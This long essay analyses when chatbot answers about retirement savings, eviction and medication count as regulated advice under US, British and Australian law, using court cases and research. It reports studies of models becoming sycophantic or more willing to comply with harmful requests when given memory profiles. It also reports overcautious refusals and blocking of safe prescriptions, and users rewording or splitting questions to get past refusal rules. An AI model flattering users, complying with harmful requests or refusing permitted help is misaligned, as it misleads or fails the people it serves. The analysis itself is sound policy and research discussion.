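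Firms need a specific permission to offer targeted support and could apply for it from 2 March 2026, according to the FCA's *PS25/22* (2025). Investment International's *FCA confirms introduction of targeted support from spring 2026* (2025) reports that a firm may offer this support only if it has reasonable grounds to think the customer will be better off with it than without it. The law firm Linklaters notes in *Target support is coming* that providers do not have to keep checking whether a suggestion still suits the customer. Representatives who work under another firm's authorization cannot offer targeted support.

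Few firms were ready to offer targeted support at first. Only 19 had been using the FCA's pre-application service in January, according to *'Slow start' expected for targeted support as rules go live* (Panayi, 2026). Targeted support is still a useful model for chatbots, because a suggestion for a defined group is easier to check than one written for a single person. An auditor could check whether "people with high-interest debt should usually repay it before investing" is sound, and then whether the chatbot puts the right people in the group. But a chatbot maker would need FCA permission to offer targeted support in Britain.

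#### Australia and *Westpac v ASIC*

Australia's Corporations Act defines financial product advice as a recommendation or opinion that is meant to influence a decision about a financial product, or could reasonably seem to be. The advice is personal if the provider has considered at least one of the person's aims, needs or financial circumstances, or if a reasonable person might expect the provider to have done so. General advice usually needs a licence too, although news media have exemptions. Only factual information is broadly free of licensing. Personal advice brings extra duties, including a duty to act in the client's best interests.

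The leading case involved a decision much like Ana's. Westpac, one of Australia's largest banks, phoned customers to encourage them to move retirement savings from other funds into their Westpac accounts. The callers said at the start that they would give only general advice. They then asked why the customer might want to combine accounts, agreed with reasons such as saving fees, and offered to arrange the transfer during the call.

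In *Westpac Securities Administration v ASIC* (2021), Australia's High Court held unanimously that Westpac had given personal advice in its phone calls to customers. A reasonable customer might have expected Westpac to have considered at least one of their aims, because Westpac's caller had just asked about them. Westpac argued that "considering" an aim meant weighing it properly against the customer's circumstances, which would have let a firm avoid a personal adviser's duties by paying less attention to its customers. The judges held that taking the aim into account was enough.

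The statement that the calls were general did not protect the bank. A chatbot could be in the same position if it told Ana its answer was general, but then asked why she wanted to move her savings, agreed that lower fees were a good reason and offered to start the transfer.

### Ana's four questions under each set of rules

The table below applies the wording of each set of rules to a chatbot whose maker has no licence but meets the compensation and business requirements. For Britain and Australia, it assumes Ana has similar savings there.

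| Ana's question | US Advisers Act | US Labor Department | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General explanation | Outside the definition | Education | Outside the definition | Factual information |
| Usual practice | Outside the definition, or impersonal | Education | Outside, unless it steers her to a particular investment | Factual information, or general advice if it steers her |
| Comparison on the facts | Unclear if it covers securities | Can be education if it shows its assumptions | Outside if it gives no view on a particular investment | Personal advice if it gives an opinion that could influence her |
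| Recommendation | Advice if it concerns securities | Advice, but outside the fiduciary rule if given only once | Regulated if it concerns a particular investment | Personal advice |

All four sets of rules allow a general explanation of how Ana could move her savings, so a chatbot that refused to give one would be stricter than any of them. The rules differ most on comparing her old plan with a new account. Suppose the old plan charges 0.4% a year and the new account would charge 0.9%. On $180,000, moving would cost her about $900 more in the first year. This calculation uses Ana's own figures, but it is only arithmetic. Under the Labor Department's approach, the chatbot could give her the result if it showed its assumptions. In Australia, the same figure could become advice if the chatbot presented it as a reason to stay in the old plan.

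The subject of an answer also matters under the Advisers Act. A chatbot that compared only taxes and withdrawal rules might not be discussing securities, but one that also compared the funds in the plan with funds outside it would be. A good answer for Ana probably needs both comparisons, and a chatbot that left out the funds to avoid discussing securities would serve her poorly.

The rules also differ on recommendations. If the chatbot tells Ana to "move it to an individual account" without naming a provider or fund, that may be too general to count as regulated advice in Britain. In Australia it could well be personal advice, since Ana would expect the chatbot to have considered what she told it. Under the Advisers Act it probably concerns securities, because moving the money usually means selling the funds in the plan. A single recommendation falls outside the Labor Department's fiduciary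 rule, whereas a British firm needs permission even for one-off targeted support. So no single cutoff on the scale from explanation to recommendation would match every country's law.

### What regulators have said about chatbots

The FCA has taken the clearest position. It does not regulate general-purpose chatbots but would probably regulate tools set up specifically to give financial advice, according to International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says*. As under OpenAI's November 2026 usage policy, the content of an answer does not by itself determine how it is treated, so Ana could get the same recommendation from a regulated tool and an unregulated chatbot.

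Gareth Fatchett of FS Legal Solicitors disputes the FCA's position in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026). The wording of British law gives his objection some support, because the test for unauthorized speakers does not require a tailored answer. A chatbot that tells a user a named fund is a good buy seems to meet that test. But a company whose assistant also writes recipes and computer code is less obviously in the business of advising on investments.

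*The Mills Review*, the FCA's July 2026 study of AI in consumer finance, found that about 26% of British adults trust general-purpose AI tools for financial advice, although few realize they would have no formal route to compensation. According to Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026), the review considered the existing regulatory boundary broadly sound. But it recommended that the FCA examine the effects of general-purpose models within three to six months. That examination would also cover pensions, mortgages and debt, according to Deloitte's *The future of AI regulation in UK financial services*.

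FCA officials have so far asked for disclaimers instead of new laws. On 19 October 2026 Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, called on AI companies to explain the limits of their models' financial advice through "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" (Grice, *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*, 2026). Three days later another official said the FCA would not advocate legislative change on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026).

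In November the regulator published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations for AI systems that can take actions for a user. It is addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. In the United States, a chatbot that can trade for Ana would also have a weaker claim to be a publisher, because both *Lowe* and the Weiss proceeding treated control over a customer's money as a sign that someone is an adviser.

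In June 2025 the SEC withdrew rules it had proposed in 2023 on conflicts of interest in the predictive tools that brokers and investment advisers use. The proposal addressed those firms, not the makers of general chatbots. Whether a chatbot maker counts as an investment adviser still depends on the definition in the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 and its exclusions.

Whether disclaimers would help depends on what they say. In the FCA's survey of 18- to 40-year-olds who invest or are considering it, 73% knew that AI can give inaccurate information, International Adviser reports. But 44% wrongly believed that regulation covers AI-generated financial information, and 32% expected compensation if they acted on it and lost money. A warning that the chatbot can make mistakes would therefore be less useful than a warning that it is unregulated and that users are unlikely to get compensation if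 its advice loses them money.

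## Applying law or medicine to one person's facts

The usual US test for legal advice is whether someone has applied the law to a particular person's circumstances. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes legal advice as interpreting and applying legal principles to guide a person's future conduct or assess their past conduct. But most states do not define the term, according to *The Overreach of Limits on "Legal Advice"* (Sudeall, 2022), and some of the existing definitions are circular. Kentucky, for example, defines law practice as any service involving "legal knowledge or legal advice".

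Courts have therefore developed the test through individual cases, many about products for people without lawyers. Legislatures wrote a similar test into the statutes that define medical practice.

### A book and a typing service

In 1965 Norman Dacey, an estate planner without a law licence, put together *How to Avoid Probate!* Probate is the court process for settling a dead person's affairs. The book had about 55 pages of text and 310 pages of forms for wills, trusts and related documents, and it sold some 600,000 copies. The New York County Lawyers' Association went to court to stop it, and two courts found Dacey guilty of unauthorized practice of law. New York's highest court reversed in 1967, adopting the dissent of Justice Stevens, an appeals judge. Another New York court later relied on that dissent in *State v. Winder*, a case about a divorce kit.

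Stevens's opinion in *New York County Lawyers' Ass'n v. Dacey* (1967) defined the essence of legal practice as advising and representing "a particular person in a particular situation". Publishing a book about the law is not legal practice, even if a reader treats a passage as the solution to their own problem. Stevens saw no reason to treat Dacey's book differently for combining an explanation with forms and instructions. Dacey never dealt with his readers, who chose the forms for themselves.

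Dacey had already lost a case in Connecticut in which the subject and many of the forms were similar. There, however, he had met customers, chosen and prepared wills and trusts for each of them, and advised them that these documents were right for their circumstances. He also earned a 6% commission on the fund shares he sold them.

Marilyn Brumbaugh's typing service in Florida fell between these two cases. She charged $50 to prepare the papers for an uncontested divorce. She asked customers about children, property and support, chose one of four sets of papers, filled it in, and explained how to file it and what to expect at the hearing. She helped several hundred people in two years. The case against her did not start with a customer's complaint, and none of her customers thought she was a lawyer.

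In *Florida Bar v. Brumbaugh* (1978), the Supreme Court of Florida held that Brumbaugh could type whatever customers had written and sell forms together with printed explanations of divorce procedure, a combination that Florida had previously prohibited. But she could not correct customers' mistakes, or ask or answer questions about which forms they needed, how best to complete them, where to file them or how to present evidence. The judges reasoned that customers had relied on her to prepare the papers properly.

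Under this ruling, Brumbaugh could sell a leaflet explaining where to file divorce papers but could not answer a customer who asked her the same question. A chatbot that followed the ruling could not tell Ben which court to send his reply to, although a printed guide could include that information. Florida later found the ruling too strict. In 1987 it began to let nonlawyers talk to customers in a limited way about forms approved by the state's highest court, and sellers of those forms may now point out errors, according to The Florida Bar. For other forms, The Florida Bar's (2026) published rules still expressly allow nonlawyers to type in what the customer has supplied in writing.

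### Software that asks the questions

Quicken Family Lawyer, a program sold by Parsons Technology in the 1990s, did much of what Brumbaugh had done, but without a human typist. It asked users questions, chose forms based on their answers and filled them in. When first opened, it displayed a disclaimer telling users to consult a lawyer, according to PastPaperHero's *Unauthorized Practice of Law Comm. v. Parsons Tech., Inc*, a summary for law students.

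The Texas committee that enforces the ban on unlicensed practice sued Parsons, alleging that the program acted as a "high tech lawyer" (quoted in Balasubramani, 2011, *Missouri Federal Court Says LegalZoom Could be Engaged in the Unauthorized Practice*). Parsons argued that legal practice required personal contact with a client. In January 1999 a federal trial judge rejected the argument and banned the program's sale in Texas. According to another student summary, by Casebriefs, the judge considered that merely advising someone whether to file a form takes legal skill.

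The Texas legislature reversed the result within months. The House Research Organization's *Exemptions for legal self-help materials from law practice definition* (1999) sets out the arguments legislators considered. Supporters of an exemption said that programs gave people the same information as books in a friendlier form, and that nobody had documented a consumer complaint about self-help materials. Opponents replied that, unlike a lawyer's client, someone harmed by a bad program could not complain to the State Bar. They also warned about "cyber lawyers", on-screen lawyers or actors who would question a user and give an opinion on the user's own problem.

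The new law excluded computer software and similar products from the practice of law if they "clearly and conspicuously state" that they are no substitute for a lawyer's advice. In *The Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc* (1999), the Fifth Circuit then lifted the ban without deciding whether the program had given legal advice.

The Texas exemption gives chatbot makers a strong argument that a chatbot can apply the law to Ben's facts without practicing law. Legislators passed it in response to a program that fitted legal documents to a user's answers, so it can hardly exclude every product that applies law to facts. They also passed it after opponents had described something much like a legal chatbot. But the exemption protects the creation, distribution and sale of products, and a court might decide that a company answering new questions every day is providing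 a continuing service.

Missouri had no such exemption when customers there sued LegalZoom, a company that sells legal documents online. A customer who wanted a will, for example, answered an online questionnaire that skipped irrelevant questions, such as those about children if the customer had none. Software put the answers into a template written by lawyers licensed in other states. Employees checked the spelling and consistency, contacted the customer about any errors, and mailed the document. One plaintiff had paid $121.95 for a will. The plaintiffs did not argue that the documents were flawed, and they had never believed they were getting legal advice.

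In *Janson et al v. LegalZoom.com, Inc* (2011), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri held that a jury could find that LegalZoom had practised law. Judge Nanette Laughrey accepted that LegalZoom could sell blank forms with general instructions. But its advertisements promised that after a few questions "LegalZoom takes over", and customers did not see the document until it arrived. Missouri treats preparing legal documents for a fee as practising law, so LegalZoom could have practised law without advising anyone.

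Laughrey gave two reasons for treating LegalZoom's service as more than self-help. First, employees reviewed the customer's answers and the finished document, an objection that a fully automated chatbot would avoid. Second, someone at LegalZoom had used Missouri law to write a program that selected provisions based on the customer's answers, which Laughrey thought little different from a lawyer interviewing a client. Automation would not avoid this objection, although nobody at a chatbot company chooses in advance which clause each user will get.

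The contract-drafting expert Ken Adams rejects both reasons in Adams Drafting's *LegalZoom and the Slippery Slope of Unauthorized-Practice-of-Law Analysis*. He points out that LegalZoom's employees did only clerical work, and that someone also has to choose the legal content of a printed kit. He would let users sue over a harmful product instead of having courts decide whether it resembles a kit or a lawyer. Balasubramani likewise finds the line between offering many forms and assembling one for the customer "awfully thin". But the two differ in practice, because someone who fills in a printed form can read each clause while deciding whether to use it, while LegalZoom's customers answered questions about a document they had not seen.

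The parties settled the case just before trial. The proposed settlement compensated Missouri customers and let LegalZoom keep selling documents in the state, according to ABA Journal's *LegalZoom Can Continue to Offer Documents in Missouri Under Proposed Settlement*. A 2010 agreement in Washington State was closer to the usual test, because it barred LegalZoom from giving individualized advice about preparing its forms.

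*Janson* also shows that a refusal rule covering only advice would leave a gap. If Ben asked a paid chatbot to write his formal reply to the landlord's claim, the chatbot might recommend nothing and still do what Missouri law counts as preparing a legal document.

### What court clerks may tell people

Court clerks face the same problem every day. In *No Legal Advice From Court Personnel* (1995), Greacen argued that the ban on "legal advice" gave them no usable rule because the phrase had no inherent meaning. The article listed nine questions clerks hear, such as "When is my answer due?" and "What does 'interrogatory' mean?" (An interrogatory is a written question one side in a lawsuit sends the other.) Greacen guessed that most clerks would answer the first and decline the second, although explaining a term seems at least as safe as calculating a deadline. He also expected clerks in the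 same court to disagree, and thought one clerk might answer differently on different days.

Greacen worried that an undefined rule lets clerks help the people they like and turn others away. A clerk could end any difficult phone call by saying that the caller wanted legal advice. The courts' own definitions did not help. Some defined legal advice partly by whether it required more legal knowledge than an average citizen has, but Greacen wrote that a clerk who knew no more than the average citizen should be fired for incompetence. Contrasting "advice" with "information" was no better, because people also act on information.

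Greacen therefore proposed replacing the phrase with specific duties, including a duty not to carry private messages to judges. These duties became the basis of the clerks' rule.

By 2022 Greacen was defending the distinction between information and advice. *Legal Information vs. Legal Advice* argues that written guidance and training have made it understandable to court staff. Clerks now commonly choose the right form for a person's stated aim and check it for missing parts, both of which Florida had forbidden Brumbaugh to do. Staff in California and Minnesota may even tell someone seeking a protective order that their account of the violence is too vague, as long as that person supplies the words.

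Greacen knows of no lawsuit over wrong information from court self-help centres, which have helped millions of people. That record is encouraging, although some mistakes may have gone unnoticed.

A chatbot maker cannot simply claim the same freedom as court staff. Greacen notes that some of the services staff provide might count as unauthorized practice if a private person provided them, and that court policies protect staff by authorizing those services. Illinois Courts' *What information Can I Provide to Court Users?* (2025) expressly gives the state's court staff this protection. The clerks' rule shows that people can learn to apply the distinction between information and advice, but it does not make the same answers lawful for everyone else.

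Sudeall argues that many courts draw the line between information and advice in a way that withholds help people need. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a federal order protected many tenants from eviction for unpaid rent, but only if they signed a declaration and gave it to their landlord. Some courts handed out the form, while others refused to mention it because they considered that legal advice. In a survey of Georgia courts that Sudeall cites, 61% neither directed tenants to the form nor told them about the order. The figure does not show how many of these courts were worried about giving advice, but a tenant who never heard of the form could lose their home because they hadn't submitted it.

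Sudeall would let court staff describe possible courses of action, explain what kinds of evidence matter and put the law into plain language, but would leave it to lawyers to judge how the law applies to a given set of facts. So she accepts the usual test but objects to courts that extend it to general explanations. The clerk's office in Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, is especially strict. It presumes that people without lawyers know the law, and forbids staff to tell them even how to do what the law requires.

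One main argument for the limits is that staff must stay neutral. Washington Courts' *What kind of legal help may court staff provide to the public?* gives this reason alongside the ban on unauthorized practice. Neutrality is a good reason for a clerk not to recommend a defence, but it does not justify hiding a form that the law makes available to every eligible tenant.

The other reply is that a little help can do harm. Simple Justice's *Free Speech Meets Legal Advice* (2023) discusses Upsolve, a nonprofit that wanted to train volunteers to help New Yorkers answer debt-collection lawsuits. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Preliminarily Enjoins New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* notes that Upsolve lost a court order protecting the plan in September 2025. The worry is that a volunteer may get someone into a legal fight without knowing enough to get them out. A client will ask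 a reasonable question that the training did not cover, and the volunteer may not realize it.

This objection has some force for chatbots. A chatbot can try to answer every follow-up question, so Ben may get no sign that the conversation has moved beyond what the chatbot can reliably answer. But refusing to explain anything also has a drawback, because, as Sudeall points out, people who get no answer from a court turn to friends, the internet or even the opposing party, which in Ben's case is the landlord.

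### Diagnosis and treatment

Medical practice acts typically list acts done to or for a patient. New York's Education Law defines medical practice as diagnosing, treating, operating or prescribing for any human disease, pain, injury, deformity or physical condition. California's Business and Professions Code restricts diagnosing, treating or prescribing for a condition "of any person". Someone who writes a leaflet about blood pressure does none of these things for any particular reader, so medical law has less need for a publisher's exclusion like the one in investment law.

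California's definition of diagnosis shows where general information ends. It includes any attempt "to ascertain or establish whether a person is suffering from" a physical or mental disorder. Consider three statements that a chatbot might make to Cara:

- "Blood-pressure drugs, dehydration and anaemia can all make people dizzy when they stand up."
- "You started the drug last week and are drinking plenty of water, so the drug is probably the cause."
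- "Skip tonight's dose."

The statement about possible causes is true whoever reads it, and does not establish what is wrong with anyone. Naming the probable cause means using Cara's facts to choose between the possibilities, as a doctor does when making a diagnosis. The word "probably" does not change this, because the definition covers an attempt to find out what is wrong, and doctors' diagnoses are often provisional. Telling her to skip a dose is a decision about her treatment.

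Some answers fall between general information and diagnosis. A chatbot could list the possible causes, ranked by how common they are among people who take Cara's drug. Each item would still be general, but Cara would probably take the top one as her diagnosis. The statutes do not specify whether ranking causes this way amounts to ascertaining what is wrong with her. The case for calling it diagnosis is stronger if the chatbot removes causes because of what she has said.

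The statutes are also broader than ordinary life would suggest. California's definition applies whether or not anyone pays, so it would literally cover a friend who says "You have the flu". Texas's definition would not. Likewise, a free chatbot's guess about Cara's dizziness could fit California's wording but not Texas's. Later sections consider payment, whether a company or its software is practising, and when software counts as a medical device.

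### Where Ben's and Cara's questions fall

The table applies the cases and statutes to the content of each answer. It does not address whether the law would treat a chatbot or its maker as a practitioner.

| Version | Ben's summons | Cara's dizziness |
|---|---|---|
| General explanation | Information, as in Dacey's book | Outside medical practice, since it diagnoses nobody |
| Usual practice | Probably information, but a prediction about his own case is closer to advice | Probably outside, unless it steers her towards a treatment |
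| Comparison on the facts | Unsettled where it judges his rights | Diagnosis if it picks out her likely cause |
| Recommendation | Advice, though Texas may exempt software with a clear warning | "Skip a dose" is treatment; "call your doctor" probably is not |

LegalZoom's questionnaire gave customers a little information about usual practice. When it asked whether they wanted to protect the person carrying out their will from liability, the screen showed that most people had answered yes. Laughrey mentioned this feature but did not rely on it. A chatbot could likewise tell Ben what most tenants do without judging his case. But the more closely the chatbot matches the group of tenants to his facts, the more the statistic becomes a prediction about him, and court staff may not predict how a case will end.

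Comparing Ben's options is harder to classify because one answer can mix several kinds of statement. "Your summons gives a hearing date of 3 March" only repeats what is in the document. "Tenants who miss the hearing usually lose" is general information. "Your landlord gave you three days' notice and the law requires five, so you have a defence" applies the law to his facts. Texas guidelines for court staff and the Arkansas Judiciary's training both treat that last kind of statement as legal advice.

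Maine's definition leaves more room for argument because it depends on whether an activity requires legal knowledge and skill to apply legal principles. Anyone can see that three days is less than five, but it may take a lawyer to know whether weekends count or whether the landlord's method of delivery changed the start date.

A chatbot could avoid the difficulty by explaining the five-day rule and how to count the days, and leaving Ben to do the counting. Under *Dacey*, that would be information. It would not necessarily be safer, because Ben might miscount and miss a defence that the chatbot could have identified. Here, the chatbot would do better under the usual test by leaving out the step Ben most needs help with.

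A chatbot can give Cara more help without applying medicine to her particular facts. Many medicine leaflets tell everyone who takes the drug not to stop it without asking a doctor, and to get urgent help if they faint or have chest pain. The chatbot can repeat those instructions to tell her what to do next without deciding why she is dizzy.

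## Personalization when the chatbot already has the facts

In the cases so far, a person or firm became a personal adviser by doing something extra for individual customers, such as choosing a trust for them or asking about their aims. A chatbot's maker takes no such step for any particular user. The chatbot answers each user individually by default, using whatever facts the prompt contains.

The chatbot may also have facts from earlier conversations. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have memory features that automatically extract a user's traits and history to shape later answers, according to *When Personalization Misleads* (2026). Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec adds a subsection on how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. If Ana mentioned her age while planning a birthday party, an answer three months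 later about retirement plans could reflect it, even though nobody had decided to advise her.

A model can tailor an answer to traits the user never stated. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that signs of race, gender and age in people's writing changed models' answers about medicine, law and government benefits. Models applied different standards of care to people of different ethnicities who described the same symptoms. A rule against personalized answers would be hard to apply because some answers that look general are already personalized.

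### Rewording and splitting a question

Suppose a company trains its model to decline personal legal questions. Ben writes, "My landlord gave me three days' notice and the law requires five. Do I have a defence?" The model declines. Ben then asks whether a tenant who got three days' notice would have a defence if the law required five. The model explains that the notice is probably defective, which is what Ben wanted to know.

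The company could make the model decline both questions, but law students and tenants' groups also ask about invented tenants. The model could ask whether the tenant is real, but it couldn't check the reply.

A rule that depends on wording also favours people who know how chatbots work, because they can reword a question and get an answer where less experienced users get a refusal. Even then, the answer is less helpful. If the question seems to be about an invented tenant, the model has little reason to ask when the hearing is or to give the number of a legal aid office.

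Ana could get around the rule by splitting her question into three:

- Does the early-withdrawal penalty apply to someone who leaves a job at 58 and keeps their savings in that employer's plan? (Usually not.)
- Does it apply if they first move the savings to an individual account? (Usually, until they are 59½.)
- What is 10% of $20,000? ($2,000.)

Ana doesn't ask for advice in any of these questions, but together the answers tell her what it would cost to move her savings and then withdraw $20,000 before she is 59½. To prevent this, the model would have to detect that the questions, perhaps spread across several conversations, concern one decision. That would require a record of Ana's affairs, so the company would need more personalization to enforce a rule against personalization.

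Splitting does little harm if the aim is to leave the choice to the user, since Ana still draws the conclusion herself. The greater risk is that she leaves out a question. If she never asks about fees, three correct answers about penalties won't reveal the omission, but an answer that addressed the whole decision could include fees.

### General answers that need personal facts

In the United States, the answer to "How long does a tenant have to respond to an eviction summons?" depends on the state. A model could list every state's rule, or it could ask Ben where he lives. If it asks, its answer is still information rather than personal advice, because the rule is the same for every tenant in Ben's state.

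Other facts may matter too, such as how the summons arrived, why the landlord wants the tenant out and whether the home is subsidized. Each added fact brings the "general" rule closer to an answer about Ben, and the personalization test does not specify where information becomes advice.

A question that includes personal facts does not always take judgment to answer, and some impersonal questions do. *WildSEEK* separates factual questions, which a single verifiable source can answer, from analytical ones, which need interpretation, comparison or advice. It classes "If I am allergic to azithromycin, can I take amoxicillin?" as factual, despite the personal medical fact, and a question about the most common job interview mistakes as analytical, though it concerns nobody in particular. The three models it tested gave more unsafe answers to analytical questions than to factual ones. The study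 did not compare personal questions with impersonal ones, but its results are a reason to consider how much judgment an answer needs as well as who the question is about.

### When the general answer is the dangerous one

Suppose Cara also takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and told the chatbot so last month. She now asks what people usually take for a headache, and the chatbot suggests 400 mg of ibuprofen. *MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of a dose that is fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone on warfarin. Unlike a printed leaflet, the chatbot had information about what else she takes. If it ignored the warfarin to keep its answer general, it would satisfy the personalization test while putting her at risk.

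The same problem appears in real conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,252 volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and identified 15,555 conversations about health. An AI judge scored the risk of each conversation in isolation. For the 5,657 conversations with relevant history, it scored the answers again using a profile drawn from the user's earlier conversations. With the profile, the share rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, depending on the country, and about one in four conversations first rated low-risk were rated high-risk.

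The high-risk share rose most in fitness and lifestyle coaching, by 26 to 30 percentage points. Fasting or heavy lifting is harmless for most adults but can seriously harm someone with an ulcer or an eating disorder. In the high-risk cases the researchers examined, the user had usually already disclosed the relevant fact.

These scores measure an AI judge's assessment of risk, not actual injuries. The profiles also show what ChatGPT could have known, which may be more than its memory supplied in a given conversation. Even so, the study counts against any rule that treats the general answer as the safe one.

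### Experiments on giving models the user's facts

*Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 14,000 scenarios in seven areas, including health and money but not law. The models answered each question once on its own and once with details such as the user's age, job, health and emotional state. With the details, the average safety rating rose from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5. But the rating combined sensitivity to risk with empathy and how well the answer fitted the user. An answer written with the user's details has an advantage on fit, so the increase probably overstates the gain in safety alone.

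The same researchers built a system that chooses which details to ask for and decides when it has enough information to answer. It asked 2.7 questions on average and raised safety scores by up to 31.6%. Asking Cara whether she takes any other medicines could help her more than refusing to answer.

User details made less difference in *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), which studied health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An AI judge with no information about the user rated typical answers 5 out of 7. The rating fell to 3 when the judge was given details showing that the user was highly vulnerable, for example because of debt, isolation or chronic illness. When the researchers added up to five personal facts to the questions, ratings for these users rose to almost 4, but remained about a point below those from the judge with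 no user information.

The remaining gap did not seem to come from users sharing the wrong facts. In health, the five facts that users said they were most likely to mention overlapped almost entirely with the five that professionals considered most relevant, though the overlap was somewhat smaller in finance. The researchers did not check the AI judge against human experts, so the direction of these results is more reliable than the exact scores.

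Models may also fail to use facts they already have. Khosravi and colleagues tested whether models could identify which of 729 invented prescriptions were safe for a particular patient. Without special training, the models did about as well without the patient's details as with them. Training with those details raised accuracy by 12 to 20 percentage points over the same training without them. Models trained without the details could catch most dangerous prescriptions, but only by blocking many safe ones. A model that cannot identify who is at risk may treat everyone as if they were, which is close to a topic-level ban.

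Another test changed one patient detail so that a drug-safety rule started or stopped applying. Average accuracy across 28 models fell from 63.6% on ordinary questions to 45.1% on the altered ones, according to *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026). The models had particular trouble when the new detail meant they should narrow or withdraw a warning. They often mentioned the change in their explanations but gave the same answer. Giving a model more facts may therefore not be enough to stop needless caution.

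Personal information can also make answers worse. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models for sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user when the model should correct or challenge them. Placing a matching user profile just before a message raised the rate of sycophancy by about 7 percentage points. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used two weeks of context from 38 people and found that memory profiles were associated with the largest increases in excessive agreement, including 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *When Personalization Misleads* reports that profiles and stored history can also lead models to make false statements that match the user's outlook. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, found in experiments that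 even harmless memories made models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

These findings may differ because of the information the models received. The studies that found benefits mostly supplied facts about a person's circumstances, such as illnesses, drugs and income. The sycophancy studies used profiles and conversations that could also reveal what the person believed or wanted to hear. If so, a model should let Ana's age and withdrawal plans affect its answer, but not her enthusiasm for moving the money. However, none of these experiments directly compares the two kinds of information, and a chatbot's memory is likely to contain both.

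### The case for keeping the test

The best defence of the personalization test is that people trust a tailored answer more, and an error in it can do more harm. Ben has less reason to check an answer that quotes his own summons than to check a general article, and he may act on the answer the same day. A model can also recognize a direct request for a verdict, such as "Should I contest this?", even if it cannot reliably identify every personal question.

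The ChatGPT health conversations support the point about stakes. Before the researchers added user profiles, 8% to 12% of conversations about general health information were high-risk, compared with 33% to 48% of those about symptoms, conditions and care. But this does not show that refusing would be the best response. One of the researchers read 128 high-risk conversations and found that 56 lacked a needed referral or played down the urgency of the problem. A better answer could fix those faults. Incorrect or harmful advice appeared in 61 conversations, and a conversation could count in both groups. Such advice is a better argument for refusing, at least where a model cannot give a reliable answer.

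The claim about trust has weaker support. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day trial at Google DeepMind in which 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot. Some versions used memories of earlier sessions or answers to a survey, and one used no personal information. Personalization did not make people feel closer to the chatbot or accept more of its impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. After the first session, people with a personalized chatbot were less willing to take its advice, although this gap later narrowed. In an exploratory analysis, the memory group accepted slightly more of the chatbot's plausible suggestions. Tailoring could still increase Ben's trust, because a conversation about a summons is very different from one about friendship.

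A chatbot can recognize requests for a verdict, though imperfectly. "Which would you pick?" is as direct as "Should I?", but "Is there any point in contesting it?" could be a request for a verdict or an explanation. *WildSEEK*'s automatic classifiers scored 0.81 to 0.83 out of 1 on a standard accuracy measure, but its analytical category combines comparisons and advice, so a company would need a different classifier to separate them.

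### Comparing options and choosing between them

The use of personal facts is a poor reason to refuse, but whether the user asks for a verdict is a useful distinction. A company could let its model compare options using all the relevant facts, and apply a stricter rule only when the model would choose for the user. Ben would then gain nothing by inventing another tenant, since both versions of his question would get a comparison but not a decision. Ana would not need to split her question, and the model could ask Ben which state he lives in. This approach would not make every comparison lawful, because the Illinois and Australian definitions can treat a comparison as advice.

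A comparison can still steer a user by leaving something out. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that personalization made every model it tested omit useful options. If Ben's profile lists a dislike of conflict, a model might not mention that he could contest the eviction. As a precaution, the model could list the standard options before looking at his profile, then apply his facts to each. Khosravi and colleagues found some support for this kind of procedure in medicine. Most of their models raised fewer false alarms when they checked each type of risk in writing before reaching a verdict.

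Comparing options without recommending one works best when the choice depends on what the person wants. Ana's old plan gives her earlier penalty-free access to her money, while a new account might offer funds she prefers. A model can explain both advantages, but only Ana can decide which matters more to her. Cara's question about ibuprofen calls for a recommendation, such as "Don't take it with warfarin unless your doctor has approved it," because a neutral list of painkillers would hide the danger.

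Ben's question has both elements. Whether three days' notice was enough is a question of law, and a comparison that left it out would omit the strongest reason to contest the notice. Whether to fight for the flat or negotiate for more time to move depends on what he wants. A model could tell him that the notice looks defective, explain what might change that conclusion, and leave the decision to him.

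## Reliance

If a chatbot tells Ben that his eviction notice looks defective, he may contest the case instead of negotiating for time to move. If the answer is wrong, he bears the loss unless someone owed him a legal duty to take care in answering. That duty depends less on how closely the answer fitted his facts than on whether the speaker should have expected him to act on it.

Courts mostly use reliance to decide who is liable for a careless answer, not who is allowed to answer. The US retirement rule, with its "primary basis" requirement, is an exception. A speaker who owes a duty of care can usually meet it by answering carefully instead of refusing.

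### A bank reference given "without responsibility"

Until the 1960s, people in England who lost money by trusting a careless statement could seldom recover it unless they had a contract with the speaker. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, changed this in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964). Hedley Byrne, an advertising agency, had placed orders for a client on terms that made the agency liable for the cost. At the agency's request, its bank asked the client's bank, Heller, whether the client was financially sound. Heller gave a favourable reference, the client failed, and the agency lost £17,000.

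The judges held that a speaker can owe a duty of care without a contract. The duty arises when someone reasonably trusts the speaker's skill or judgment, and the speaker knows or should know it. Lawyers call a breach of this duty negligent misstatement. Hedley Byrne still lost, because Heller had said it gave the reference "without responsibility".

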